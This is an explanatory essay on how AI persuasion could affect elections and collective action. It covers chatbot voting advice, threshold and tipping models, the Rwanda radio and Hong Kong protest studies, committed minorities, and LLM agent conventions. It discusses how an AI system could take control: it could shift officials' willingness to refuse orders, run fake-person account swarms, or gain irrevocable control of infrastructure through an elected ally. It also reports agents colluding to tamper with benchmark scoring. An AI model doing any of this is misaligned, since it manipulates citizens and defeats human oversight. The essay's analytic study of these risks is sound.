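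Longer conversations produced many more recommendations. Yale researchers asked about 2,500 regular chatbot users in 35 states to look up their Senate race however they liked, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026). When journalists tested five chatbots for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), all five first declined to recommend anyone, but all except Google's Gemini supplied a list after two or three prompts. An audit based on single questions, like the Princeton one, will probably miss much of the advice that people get by persisting.

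Assistants could also keep people from voting without persuading them of anything. NPR describes a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which judged that 5.9% of chatbot answers about voting procedure contained errors that might lead someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. Anthropic objected that part of the testing bypassed some of Claude's safeguards, but the researchers said a separate check through the ordinary website gave similar results.

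Chatbot advice may matter most in minor races, where voters have less information of their own to weigh against a chatbot's answer and fewer votes usually separate the candidates. Several voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* relied on chatbots mainly for local contests that newspapers barely covered.

None of these counts and audits measured votes, so they don't estimate AI's effect on any 2026 result. A texting firm could measure its effect by choosing at random which precincts to contact and comparing the official returns. Measuring the effect of an assistant that people everywhere already use is much harder, because no comparable group lacks access to it.

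### One tilt across many races

Rival campaigns push voters in opposite directions, so much of their persuasion cancels out. A widely used assistant with a consistent political slant would push voters the same way in every race. This difference matters most when many races together decide who controls a legislature.

In 21 even races with independent margins and the same 4-point standard deviation, a party that needs 11 wins for a majority has a 50% chance of getting one. If a campaign shifts the margin by 1 point in every race, but a separate coin toss decides which party benefits in each, the party's chance in any one race is equally likely to be 59.9% or 40.1%. That averages to 50%, so its chance of a majority is still 50%. If one assistant instead shifts all 21 races by 1 point towards the same party, that party wins about two more seats on average, and its chance of a majority rises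 to 82%. The same shift in a single race would raise the party's chance of winning that race only to 59.9%.

National events move many real races together, so the races are not independent. If all 21 margins were identical, the chamber would behave like a single race and the gain would be 9.9 points instead of 32. The true gain lies between these two figures, whereas it would be zero if the tilts fell at random.

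The Princeton audits found traces of both patterns. The tilt from memory favoured each user's own party, so it would roughly cancel out if equally many people on each side used the assistant and it moved them equally far. On a set of repeated news questions, however, answers leaned towards the Democratic side by about 0.93 points on a scale from −3 to +3, with nearly the same average before and after the vote. Two AI models rated the answers, and it is hard to define a perfectly neutral answer about a politician's rally. The ratings also don't measure whether the answers persuaded anyone. The Democrats won a majority in the midterms, according to Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* (2026), but that is no evidence that chatbots helped them.

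A common tilt could also come from the sources chatbots cite rather than from the developer. Uno TV also describes a report by Caucus AI, a research project that monitors chatbots. The report found that the share of ChatGPT's midterm answers citing anonymous, AI-written voter guides rose from 7% in August to 18% in September. The researchers bought web addresses in real candidates' names for $12, and chatbots were citing the fake sites within 48 hours. Someone who planted the same slant in such sources for many races could influence all of those races without access to the model.

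### When persuaders choose how close the vote is

The margin calculation takes the closeness of a race as given. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models mathematically what happens if those in power can choose how close it is. A ruling elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change at random from period to period. The elite can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can pay to move opinion, but each further point costs more than the last. AI's only effect in the model is to make persuasion cheaper.

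In the final period, the elite moves opinion just to the 50% line if that costs less than the policy is worth, and otherwise leaves it alone. If moving opinion by a distance x costs kx² and the policy is worth H, the elite will move opinion by at most √(H/k). If this limit is 5 points, an elite with 42% support does nothing, because it needs 8 more points. If AI cuts k to a quarter of its original value, the limit doubles to 10 points, so the elite moves opinion by 8 points and gets its policy. A gradual fall in the cost of persuasion therefore produces a sudden change in policy when the limit reaches 8 points.

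Before the final period, the elite must also consider that it may later want the opposite policy. Switching is cheapest from an even split, so a single elite never moves opinion further from 50% and often moves it closer. Kunievsky proves that cheaper persuasion never makes a step towards the middle smaller. He calls this polarisation, meaning an even division of opinion rather than hostility between the two sides.

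When two opposed elites alternate in power, an even split also makes it easy for the rival to reverse the policy. The elite in office may therefore prefer to push support so far past 50% that the rival would not pay to bring it back, which Kunievsky calls a semi-lock. If the rival will pay for at most 10 points of movement, 60% support is enough. In Kunievsky's simulations, expensive persuasion could keep opinion locked, while very cheap persuasion drew it back to an even split because the next government could reverse any majority.

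If the model is right, a risk estimate based on today's margins could be too low, because cheap persuasion would make future decisions closer and small shifts in opinion more powerful. But the model leaves out uncertainty, which the margin calculation depends on. The elite in the model knows public support exactly and can stop at 50%. If its estimate of support had a standard error of 4 points, an elite that stopped there would lose half the time, so it would want a cushion of several points. The model also assumes that only the ruling side can move opinion in any period and that the public never drifts or resists on its own. Kunievsky offers no data on whether governments behave this way, so the model is better evidence that cheap persuasion could change margins than of the direction of the change.

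### From a changed result to a takeover

An AI system that chose the winner of an election would not hold power as a result. Officials would still have to certify the result, and Congress would still have to count the electoral votes. According to the National Archives' *2020 Electoral College Results*, members objected to the votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania in January 2021, neither chamber sustained the objections, and violent unrest at the Capitol delayed certification until 3:44 a.m. the next day. Congress still counted the votes as the states had cast them.

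The winner would then have to act in the AI system's favor, probably without knowing it. A president who opposed AI regulation might still need Congress to repeal a law, and courts could block an order. Developers might keep their own safeguards after the law stopped requiring them. The system would also need to be able to exploit any gap that appeared.

Voters can also change their minds. Trump's narrow victory in 2016 gave him four years in office, and he lost the next election. The most dangerous election would therefore be one whose winner could make a lasting change within a single term, such as giving an AI system irrevocable control of weapons or infrastructure.

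Suppose, with invented numbers, that persuasion shifts an even race by 1 point and so adds 9.9 percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning. Suppose also that this candidate is 30 percentage points more likely than the opponent to remove an important safeguard, and that removing it raises the probability of a takeover by 1 percentage point. The persuasion then adds 0.099 × 0.30 × 0.01, or about 0.03 percentage points, to the probability of a takeover. An analyst could be wrong about the 0.30 or the 0.01 by a factor of ten, and no persuasion experiment would reveal the mistake.

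## Threshold models of collective action

No rule sets how many people must join a strike, or how many officials must refuse an order, for the action to succeed. People deciding whether to take part watch what others do, because striking with a thousand colleagues is safer than striking with three. The effect of persuading one person therefore depends on how others respond, and the margin calculation for elections does not include those responses.

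*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyses choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will act too. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if nobody else has. Thresholds depend on people's circumstances as well as their convictions. A teacher without tenure may want a strike more than a tenured colleague does and still have a higher threshold, because she can be fired more easily.

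### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter gives the example of a crowd of 100 people, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, two are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

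The altered crowd contains two people with a threshold of 2, and lowering either one's threshold by 1 raises the number of rioters from one back to 100. Lowering anyone else's by 1 does not change that number. A researcher who tried a slightly persuasive message on one randomly chosen member of the crowd would see no effect on the riot 98 times out of 100.

Chance alone can also decide the outcome. Granovetter imagines a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0%, so nobody riots. Another 14% contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so they stop at one rioter. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others produce many, even though they are all drawn from the same population.

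### The social multiplier

For a large population, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r is acting now, a share F(r) will be acting a moment later. Participation settles at an equilibrium where r = F(r), so the share acting equals the share whose thresholds are met.

Suppose a campaign then brings in an additional share d directly. The newcomers meet the thresholds of some further people, who meet the thresholds of others. How far this goes depends on s, the slope of F at the equilibrium. With a slope of 0.5, every 100 newcomers bring in another 50, who bring in 25, and so on. The total change Δ is the direct change plus everything that follows from it, so

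Δ = d + sΔ, and therefore Δ = d/(1 − s)

The social multiplier is 1/(1 − s), where s is the slope, so it equals 2 at a slope of 0.5 and 10 at a slope of 0.9. The multiplier of 1.25 in the earlier example corresponds to a slope of 0.2. At a slope of 1, each newcomer brings in one more and the chain no longer dies out, so participation jumps to another equilibrium that may be far away. Granovetter's original crowd has exactly one person at each threshold, so the slope is 1 throughout, which is why one missing person matters so much.

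Proportional effects and tipping are thus two ends of one scale. Simple multiplication works if the slope stays near 0, and it needs only a fixed correction if the slope is constant. It fails when the slope changes as participation grows, most severely as the slope approaches 1. Persuasion experiments can help estimate d, but not s.

### Approaching a tipping point

Granovetter also examined thresholds that follow a bell curve. He held the average threshold at 25% and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation grew to about 12.2 points, the equilibrium number of rioters rose gradually to about 6 in 100, then jumped to nearly 100. The wider spread put more people at the extremes, including enough with low thresholds to start the chain, even though the average person was no more willing to riot than before.

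A persuasion campaign might instead lower everyone's threshold by the same amount. The table shows the resulting equilibrium when the standard deviation stays at 10 points and participation starts from zero.

| Average threshold | Share participating | Slope s | Social multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| 24% | 1.1% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 23% | 1.6% | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 22% | 2.6% | 0.61 | 2.6 |
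| 21% | nearly 100% | near 0 | 1.0 |

An analyst who had watched the average threshold fall from 25% to 22% would have seen participation rise by about 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points in three steps. If the analyst expected the next step to add as much as the last, the forecast would be 3.7%. Doubling the last increase, to allow for the growth in the increases, would give just under 5%. Both forecasts would be too low by a factor of more than 20, because the next step passes the tipping point. That point lies at an average threshold of about 21.4%, where participation is still only 4.8%.

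The slope had nearly tripled, so it would have given some warning. But to measure it, the analyst would need to know the thresholds of people who had not yet acted, or observe how people responded to one another.

The jump is also hard to reverse. If people drop out when participation falls below their threshold, which Granovetter's simplest version excludes, the average threshold in this example would have to rise to about 79% before participation collapsed. This asymmetry matters if the people are officials deciding whether to refuse an order that would hand control to an AI system. With an average threshold of 21%, nearly all of them end up refusing. If the system had raised the average to 22% beforehand, only 2.6% would refuse, but the same increase after the refusals had spread would have almost no effect.

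A temporary push can have a permanent effect too. At an average threshold of 22%, participation has stable equilibria at 2.6% and near 100%, and an unstable one at 7.8%. Participation sinks back to 2.6% if it is below 7.8% and grows by itself if it is above. If a campaign got 10% of people to act at once, participation would therefore keep rising even if the campaign stopped and its persuasive effect faded. At an average threshold of 25%, the campaign would need to get more than 14.4% of people to act. The economist Thomas Schelling built a similar model at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that several equilibria are possible.

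If thresholds are spread widely enough, participation changes smoothly instead of jumping. For a bell curve with a standard deviation above about 40 points, the slope of the cumulative distribution never reaches 1, whatever the average is. An analyst therefore needs to know the whole distribution of thresholds, which nobody can observe directly. Granovetter suggests inferring it afterwards from the order in which people acted, then using their characteristics to predict thresholds elsewhere.

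Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier to predict behavior from thresholds, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted adoption in the other five. When the women's characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model predicted worse than ordinary regression. Above that level it did far better, but Granovetter cautions that researchers could not have measured some of those characteristics in advance. Predicting a revolt would be harder still, because people who fear punishment hide how willing they are to join.

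### Who can see whom

In the simplest threshold model, everyone reacts to the whole crowd. Granovetter also simulated crowds in which friends had more influence than strangers. For the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, this change reduced the most common outcome from 100 rioters to one. The altered crowd, which had stopped at one rioter in the simplest model, rarely got beyond five or ten.

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) works out when a single person can set off a cascade that covers a large part of a network. Each person in the model watches only their own contacts and acts once a certain fraction of them have acted. If that fraction is 18%, one active contact is enough to move a person with five contacts (20%) but not a person with six (about 17%). Watts calls people vulnerable if one active contact is enough to move them.

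For a large cascade to start, vulnerable people must be connected to one another in a cluster that extends through the network. Watts derives the condition

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of people who have k contacts, ρₖ is the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing both sides by z makes the condition easier to interpret. A randomly chosen connection must lead, on average, to more than one further connection through a vulnerable person. This is the network counterpart of a slope above 1, since each new participant must bring in more than one other on average.

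With a threshold of 18%, large cascades occurred in Watts's simulations only when people had between about one and six contacts on average. When people have too few contacts, a cascade runs out of people to reach. When they have too many, a single active contact is not enough to make most of them act. Near the upper end of the range, large cascades were very rare but covered almost the entire network, and the people who started them looked no different from those who didn't start any.

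Targeting the best-connected people therefore helped near the lower end of the range, where they were far more likely than average to trigger a large cascade. Near the upper end, the number of contacts varied less from person to person, and targeting the best-connected brought little advantage.

These results apply to cascades started by one person, or a very small group, in a randomly connected network. Real friendships form clusters, and an AI system could persuade many people at once. If it persuaded several per cent of a population, many people would have two or three active contacts from the beginning, and a cascade could start in a network too dense for one person to trigger one.

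### When one source is not enough

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple contagions, which can spread through contact with one person, from complex contagions, which require contact with at least two people who have already acted. News of a job can spread through a single acquaintance, but a decision to strike usually takes more than one. They argue that costly, risky or controversial behaviour often spreads as a complex contagion. A strike becomes safer and more likely to succeed as others join. People also find a claim more credible, and an unusual act more legitimate, when several acquaintances support it, and excitement can build in a crowd.

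The number of sources differs from the number of exposures. If each meeting with an infected person carries a 5% risk of infection, 20 meetings with the same person carry a risk of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For a complex contagion, 20 conversations with the same enthusiast still count as one source. An AI assistant that raised the same subject every day might likewise count as one source.

Centola and Macy used formal models to show that a behaviour spreads well on different networks when people adopt it only after several of their contacts have. Ties between socially distant people, which they call long ties, carry news and diseases quickly because one tie is enough to bridge two communities. A risky or demanding behaviour needs a wide bridge, made of several ties between the same groups. Replacing local ties with long ones can therefore slow its spread, and Centola and Macy suggest this may partly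 explain why social movements often spread from one neighbouring area to the next.

Counting the people persuaded can therefore be misleading. Suppose a company has 20 teams of five, and each employee will refuse an order only after two teammates have refused. An AI system that persuades one person in every team gets 20 refusals. If it instead persuades two people in each of ten teams, also 20 people, their teammates follow and the total is 50. Persuasion experiments on strangers resemble the first case. A system that ran many accounts posing as different people might supply the several sources that a complex contagion needs, but only for those who believed the accounts were real people.

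### Radio propaganda in Rwanda

To test these ideas on real events, researchers need persuasion that reached some communities and missed others for reasons unrelated to their willingness to act. Rwanda provided such a case because hills blocked radio signals to some areas. During the 1994 genocide, in which soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, calculated which parts of 1,065 villages could receive broadcasts from its two transmitters. He compared villages within the same commune and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception came mainly from the hills.

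Yanagizawa-Drott measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for individual violence. Full RTLM coverage raised the number prosecuted in a village by 62% to 69% compared with no coverage. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which did not incite violence to the same degree, had no detectable effect. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

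Individual violence rose only where people could receive the station themselves, while militia violence also rose when villages within 10 kilometres had reception. Roughly 22,000 militia perpetrators, 29% of all those prosecuted for militia violence, were attributed to the broadcasts. About 6,000 of these were attributed to reception in their own village and 16,000 to spillovers from nearby villages.

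The total effect on militia violence was therefore about 3.7 times the direct effect, which would correspond to a slope of 0.73. Individual violence showed no multiplier between villages. This comparison is rough because the direct effect already includes any influence among people in the same village, and because the spillover estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that extends down to about a quarter of the central figure.

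Yanagizawa-Drott also examined whether violence rose faster at higher levels of radio coverage. Militia violence hardly changed as coverage rose from low levels, then increased sharply once a large share of the village could listen, as a threshold model would predict. The curve for individual violence, if anything, flattened. But the confidence intervals are wide. He also tested whether reception in a village and reception nearby reinforced each other. He found weak evidence that they did for militia violence as a share of all violence, but could not rule out zero effect on the amount of militia violence. The study provides much stronger evidence that people influenced one another than that the response had a tipping point.

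Some of the uncertainty comes from the data, because prosecutions are an imperfect record of participation, and where more Tutsi died, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone. Yanagizawa-Drott checked the main result against deaths reported in a household survey and again found an effect of radio reception.

Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a comment on an early draft, raises the more basic objection that an estimate of the radio's local effect cannot disprove political scientist Scott Straus's argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Every village in the comparison was in a country whose government was organising the killing. Straus had also interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, most of whom said that radio was not the main reason they took part. They described local elites and young men going from place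 to place to recruit others. Yanagizawa-Drott considers these accounts consistent with his results, because the radio may have persuaded a few organisers who then mobilised everyone else.

The objection is especially important when applying the 10% figure to AI. Besides changing opinions, RTLM told listeners that the government would not punish killing or looting. It also threatened those who refused to take part, at a time when militias and soldiers were killing thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide. This changed the real risks of joining and of staying out. A chatbot without a state behind it could argue for violence, but it could not make such promises or threats credible.

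A broadcast is also public, so people who hear it know that their neighbours may have heard it too. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), an earlier version of the study, proposed that the radio worked partly as a coordination device and had more effect on violence that required coordination. People who talk privately with a chatbot don't learn from it what anyone else has heard, so these conversations may change as many opinions as a broadcast and still produce less collective action.

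### A protest in Hong Kong

In a threshold model, convincing people that more of the others will act has the same effect as lowering their thresholds. The average threshold in the example above is 22%. If everyone believed that participation was always one percentage point higher than it really was, the crowd would behave as if the average were 21%, and nearly everyone would join.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found the opposite response in a field experiment. They studied the Hong Kong democracy movement's annual 1 July march and recruited more than 1,200 students at one university. A week before the march, the students stated whether they planned to go and how many others they thought would. The day before, the researchers told a random subset how many of their fellow participants planned to go. Afterwards, all the students reported whether they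 had gone.

Students who had underestimated how many others planned to go now expected a larger turnout and became less likely to go themselves. Those who had overestimated the number expected a smaller turnout and became more likely to go. Cantoni and colleagues had to analyse the two groups separately because the opposite effects could have cancelled out in an overall average.

The outcome is self-reported, but a separate test suggested that the students were willing to answer truthfully about sensitive political views. Two common sources of error would also have pushed the result the other way, towards following the crowd. The students might have taken high turnout as a sign that the cause was good, or tried to please the researchers by doing what seemed popular.

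Cantoni and colleagues find suggestive evidence for several explanations. Students may have felt less needed once they learned that enough others would march. They thought a larger protest was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Marching in a small protest may also signal commitment more strongly than marching in a large one.

The multiplier formula can also cover such behaviour, with a negative slope. At a slope of −0.5, every 100 people a campaign brings in lead 50 others to stay at home, and some of those 50 return when turnout falls. The multiplier is 1/1.5, or 0.67, so an estimate that ignored these reactions would be 50% too high. Granovetter's basic model rules out such reactions, because a person whose threshold has been met stays in as the crowd grows. He acknowledged that some cautious people might join a riot at 50% participation and leave at 90%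 for fear of reprisals.

The experiment doesn't show that protests in general work this way. Cantoni and colleagues think people are most likely to respond to others' turnout by staying home when the protest is part of a long-running movement and the government protects basic rights, as Hong Kong's then did. They expect safety in numbers may matter more in a single confrontation that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. Estimates for an uprising should therefore not use a slope measured at an annual march, and the Rwandan spillovers are an equally poor guide to a peaceful campaign.

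Attending one protest can also affect whether people attend later ones. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used incentives to bring randomly chosen Hong Kong students to a protest, and found that this was associated with higher protest attendance a year later. The students' political beliefs and preferences had not changed, so a survey of opinions would have missed the effect.

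## Committed minorities and critical mass

A persuasion campaign can lower many people's thresholds a little, or it can add a few people who will act whatever the others do. In the previous section's example, the crowd's thresholds averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Lowering everyone's threshold by about 3.6 points takes this crowd past its tipping point, and so does adding people who always act until they make up about 3.8% of the crowd. A temporary push has to bring out more than 14.4% of the crowd, because the people it recruits can drop out again.

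A committed minority is a group that promotes one option and never changes its own behaviour. The critical mass is the smallest such group that overturns an established convention. The members' only advantage is that nobody can influence them, so they need not be more eloquent or powerful than anyone else. An AI system could create a committed minority by persuading real people to stick to one option, or by running accounts that pass for people.

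### The naming game

Much of the theory uses the naming game, a model of how people settle on a shared word for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analysed a version with two words, A and B. Each person has a list containing one word or both. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker says a word from their list to a randomly chosen listener. If the word is new to the listener, they add it to their list. If the listener already has it, both people keep only that word.

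A listener who uses only B therefore has to hear A twice in a row, first to add A and then to drop B, because hearing B in between undoes the first step. If everyone else still says B, a committed group of 5% gives a listener a 0.25% chance of hearing A twice in a row. A group of 10% gives a 1% chance, so doubling the group quadruples the chance, even before converts begin to spread A themselves.

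Xie and colleagues start with everyone using B except the committed group. For a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone, they derive a critical mass of

p = 5/2 − (3/2)(∛(5 + √24) − 1)² − (3/2)(∛(5 − √24) − 1)² ≈ 9.8%

The table gives the states in which the population settles, found by solving their equations. All figures are shares of the whole population.

| Committed to A | Others using only A | Others using both | Others using only B |
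|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 88.6% |
| 9% | 4.9% | 12.0% | 74.1% |
| Just under 9.8% | 9.6% | 15.6% | 65.0% |
| Just over 9.8% | 90.2% | 0% | 0% |

A group of 10% converts the whole population, but an analyst who had seen only the 5% group would predict that it converts about 2%.

Below the critical mass, the population can still adopt the minority's view by chance, but the average wait grows exponentially with population size, whereas above it the time to consensus grows only logarithmically. Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, compared the wait below 10% to the age of the universe in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Minority Rules* (2011). That comparison applies to large populations. The threshold is much less sharp in a group of twenty, where a run of lucky encounters may be enough to change the majority view.

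The existence of a critical mass is a more robust result than the 10% figure. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found a critical mass across a family of related models. But the threshold falls to about 7% if only the listener updates, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), and lies between 10% and 40% if people differ in how committed they are, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017). *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) simulated group conversations using recorded contacts among 327 people at a French high school. In these simulations, a single committed person could overturn the norm.

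In some models, the size of the minority mainly determines how long change takes. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) models committed members who can move around a network, and in many of its simulations the population always tipped eventually.

### An experiment with people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the software paired players at random, and both typed a name for the face. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their own partner's answer and earned nothing extra for agreement across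 the group, but every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began entering a different name and never changed it.

In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name caught on only in the group with the extra confederate.

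The familiar figure of 25% is the size of the smallest minority that succeeded, and the largest that failed was 21%. The tipping point can't be located more exactly from ten small groups. In the study's model, it is about 24% for large populations, but anywhere from 20% to 30% over short periods.

In that model, each player uses the name they have met most often in roughly their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of a player's partners are confederates and everyone else still uses the old name, the player has about a 1.4% chance of meeting the new name in at least seven of 12 encounters. If only a tenth are confederates, the chance is about 0.005%, nearly 300 times smaller. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to switch.

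The size of the minority needed in this model depends heavily on how many past encounters people remember. Centola and colleagues calculate that it would take a minority somewhat above 10% to tip people who remember only four encounters, and 40% to tip people who remember 100. They say that 25% is not a universal value.

If the tipping point could be predicted for each population, no universal value would be needed. Shymanski and colleagues report that Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler showed in controlled experiments in 2021 that measurable features of a population do predict where it tips. This is encouraging for laboratory groups, where experimenters can set the rewards for conforming. To predict where a country's attitude to AI regulation would tip, someone would first have to find out how much people value conforming and how much each of them wants change.

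### Why the percentages do not carry over to politics

Szymanski suggested in 2011 that the overthrow of dictators in Tunisia and Egypt resembled the 10% result. But the naming game doesn't model police repression, and its agents don't care which word wins. Xie and colleagues write that their model suits situations in which people lose little by changing their opinion. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) likewise assumes that most people favour neither option. Centola's players had no reason to prefer one name for the face over another, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Voters who oppose a law have reasons for opposing it, and they lose no money when they disagree with the next person they meet.

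In Centola and colleagues' model, a committed minority can overturn the status quo even when everyone mildly prefers it. Making the old name worth twice as much as the new one increased the required size of the minority by an amount they describe as marginal. When the new name was worth twice as much, a minority of less than 10% was enough. But the model assumes that everyone has the same preference, and that everyone outside the minority will switch once enough others use the new name. Political opponents want different things, and some of them will never switch.

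Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, added a second committed group that defends the old option. Solving their equations shows that a defending group of 10% raises the critical mass only from about 10% to about 13%. More importantly, neither side can ever win everyone over. Once both committed groups exceed about 16% of the population, the tipping point disappears, and opinion shifts smoothly as the groups grow or shrink. Where more than a sixth of the public is immovable on each side of a question, this model gives no reason to expect a jump, and a proportional estimate based on the local slope may be good enough.

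Group identity can also block tipping, as Ehret, Constantino and colleagues found in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2022). A plausible reason is that once an option signals which side someone is on, adopting it lowers their standing in their own group, and seeing opponents use it becomes a reason to avoid it.

Observed cases don't provide a better estimate of the critical mass. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates ranging from 3.5%, a figure associated with protest movements, to 40%. These estimates concern different kinds of change, and most come from observation or models rather than experiments that varied only the size of the minority.

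The experiment is a better guide to small, bounded groups that reward coordination, and Centola and colleagues suggest it is most likely to apply in organisations. Whether engineers routinely double-check an AI system's work or report its odd behaviour may depend on conventions of this kind. A quarter of a 20-person team is only five people, compared with 65 million for a quarter of the roughly 260 million American adults.

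### Populations of AI agents

Companies increasingly let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, work with one another. The agents' conventions could then become a target themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated efforts to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of agents' collective behaviour, though the incident does not show that a committed minority steered them.

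In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game. In a typical trial, 24 copies of one model chose among ten names, scored points for matching and saw a record of their last five rounds. Copies of three of the four models agreed on a name by about the fifteenth round, and copies of the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 also agreed.

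With some pairs of names, agents that started with no preference became biased towards one name through their interactions, and the group usually settled on that name. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the name the group had not settled on. Above a critical mass, the whole population switched to the added agents' name, but replacing the favoured name took more of these agents than replacing the alternative. Passaro and colleagues report that the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67% across models.

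Population size can change both which convention a group adopts and how stable that convention is. According to Passaro and colleagues, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that for some pairs of words, small groups of Llama agents reached agreement but groups above a critical size never did. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that as a population grows, the critical mass can rise or fall before levelling off. A safety test on a few dozen agents may therefore be a poor guide to how thousands would behave.

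*Indirect tipping* also measured the critical mass for each pair among eight options, in both directions. In one population, 3% of committed agents could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while others could not be displaced by any number of them. A population that resisted a direct change could sometimes reach the same convention through a third one, with fewer committed agents. This was uncommon, and among routes with one intermediate step, fewer than 10% needed less total commitment than the direct change. Still, testing only direct challenges could make a population look more stable than it is.

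In the earlier experiments, any agent could meet any other, but Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, with behaviour taken from four language models. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest. For most of the models, populations on networks were easier to tip than fully mixed ones, but one model showed the opposite when the committed agents challenged the group's preferred convention.

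These agents chose between labels that earned the same points. A rule against exceeding their instructions is different, because developers train agents to follow it and other software may enforce it. None of the three papers tests whether a committed minority could overturn such a rule.

### What AI agents can tell us about people

Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for human participants. Shymanski and colleagues cite assessments that language models are inconsistent and biased in social simulations. The AI and human experiments also differ in ways that should affect the critical mass. The agents remembered 3 to 5 rounds, while Centola's human players behaved as if they remembered 9 to 13, and in Centola's model a shorter memory lowers the critical mass. Copies of one model also share quirks that a group of people would not.

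The critical mass in the AI studies ranges from 2% to 67%, so there is no single AI figure to compare with 25%. The AI studies do show that tipping can occur among AI agents, and they suggest ideas to test on people, such as that a change may be much easier in one direction than in the other. The agreement between human and AI studies is less independent than it looks, because Andrea Baronchelli co-authored Centola's experiment and all these AI papers. He also co-authored the best-known warning about AI swarms.

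### AI swarms and fabricated people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. It warns that a swarm could create a "synthetic consensus". People judge what is normal partly by what their peers appear to think, so thousands of seemingly independent voices could shift their views, and the swarm might lead them to act on what they now see as normal.

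Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their main historical example is weak evidence of mass influence. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the cost and speed limits that held back such human-run campaigns. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the next campaign will reach a broader audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging.

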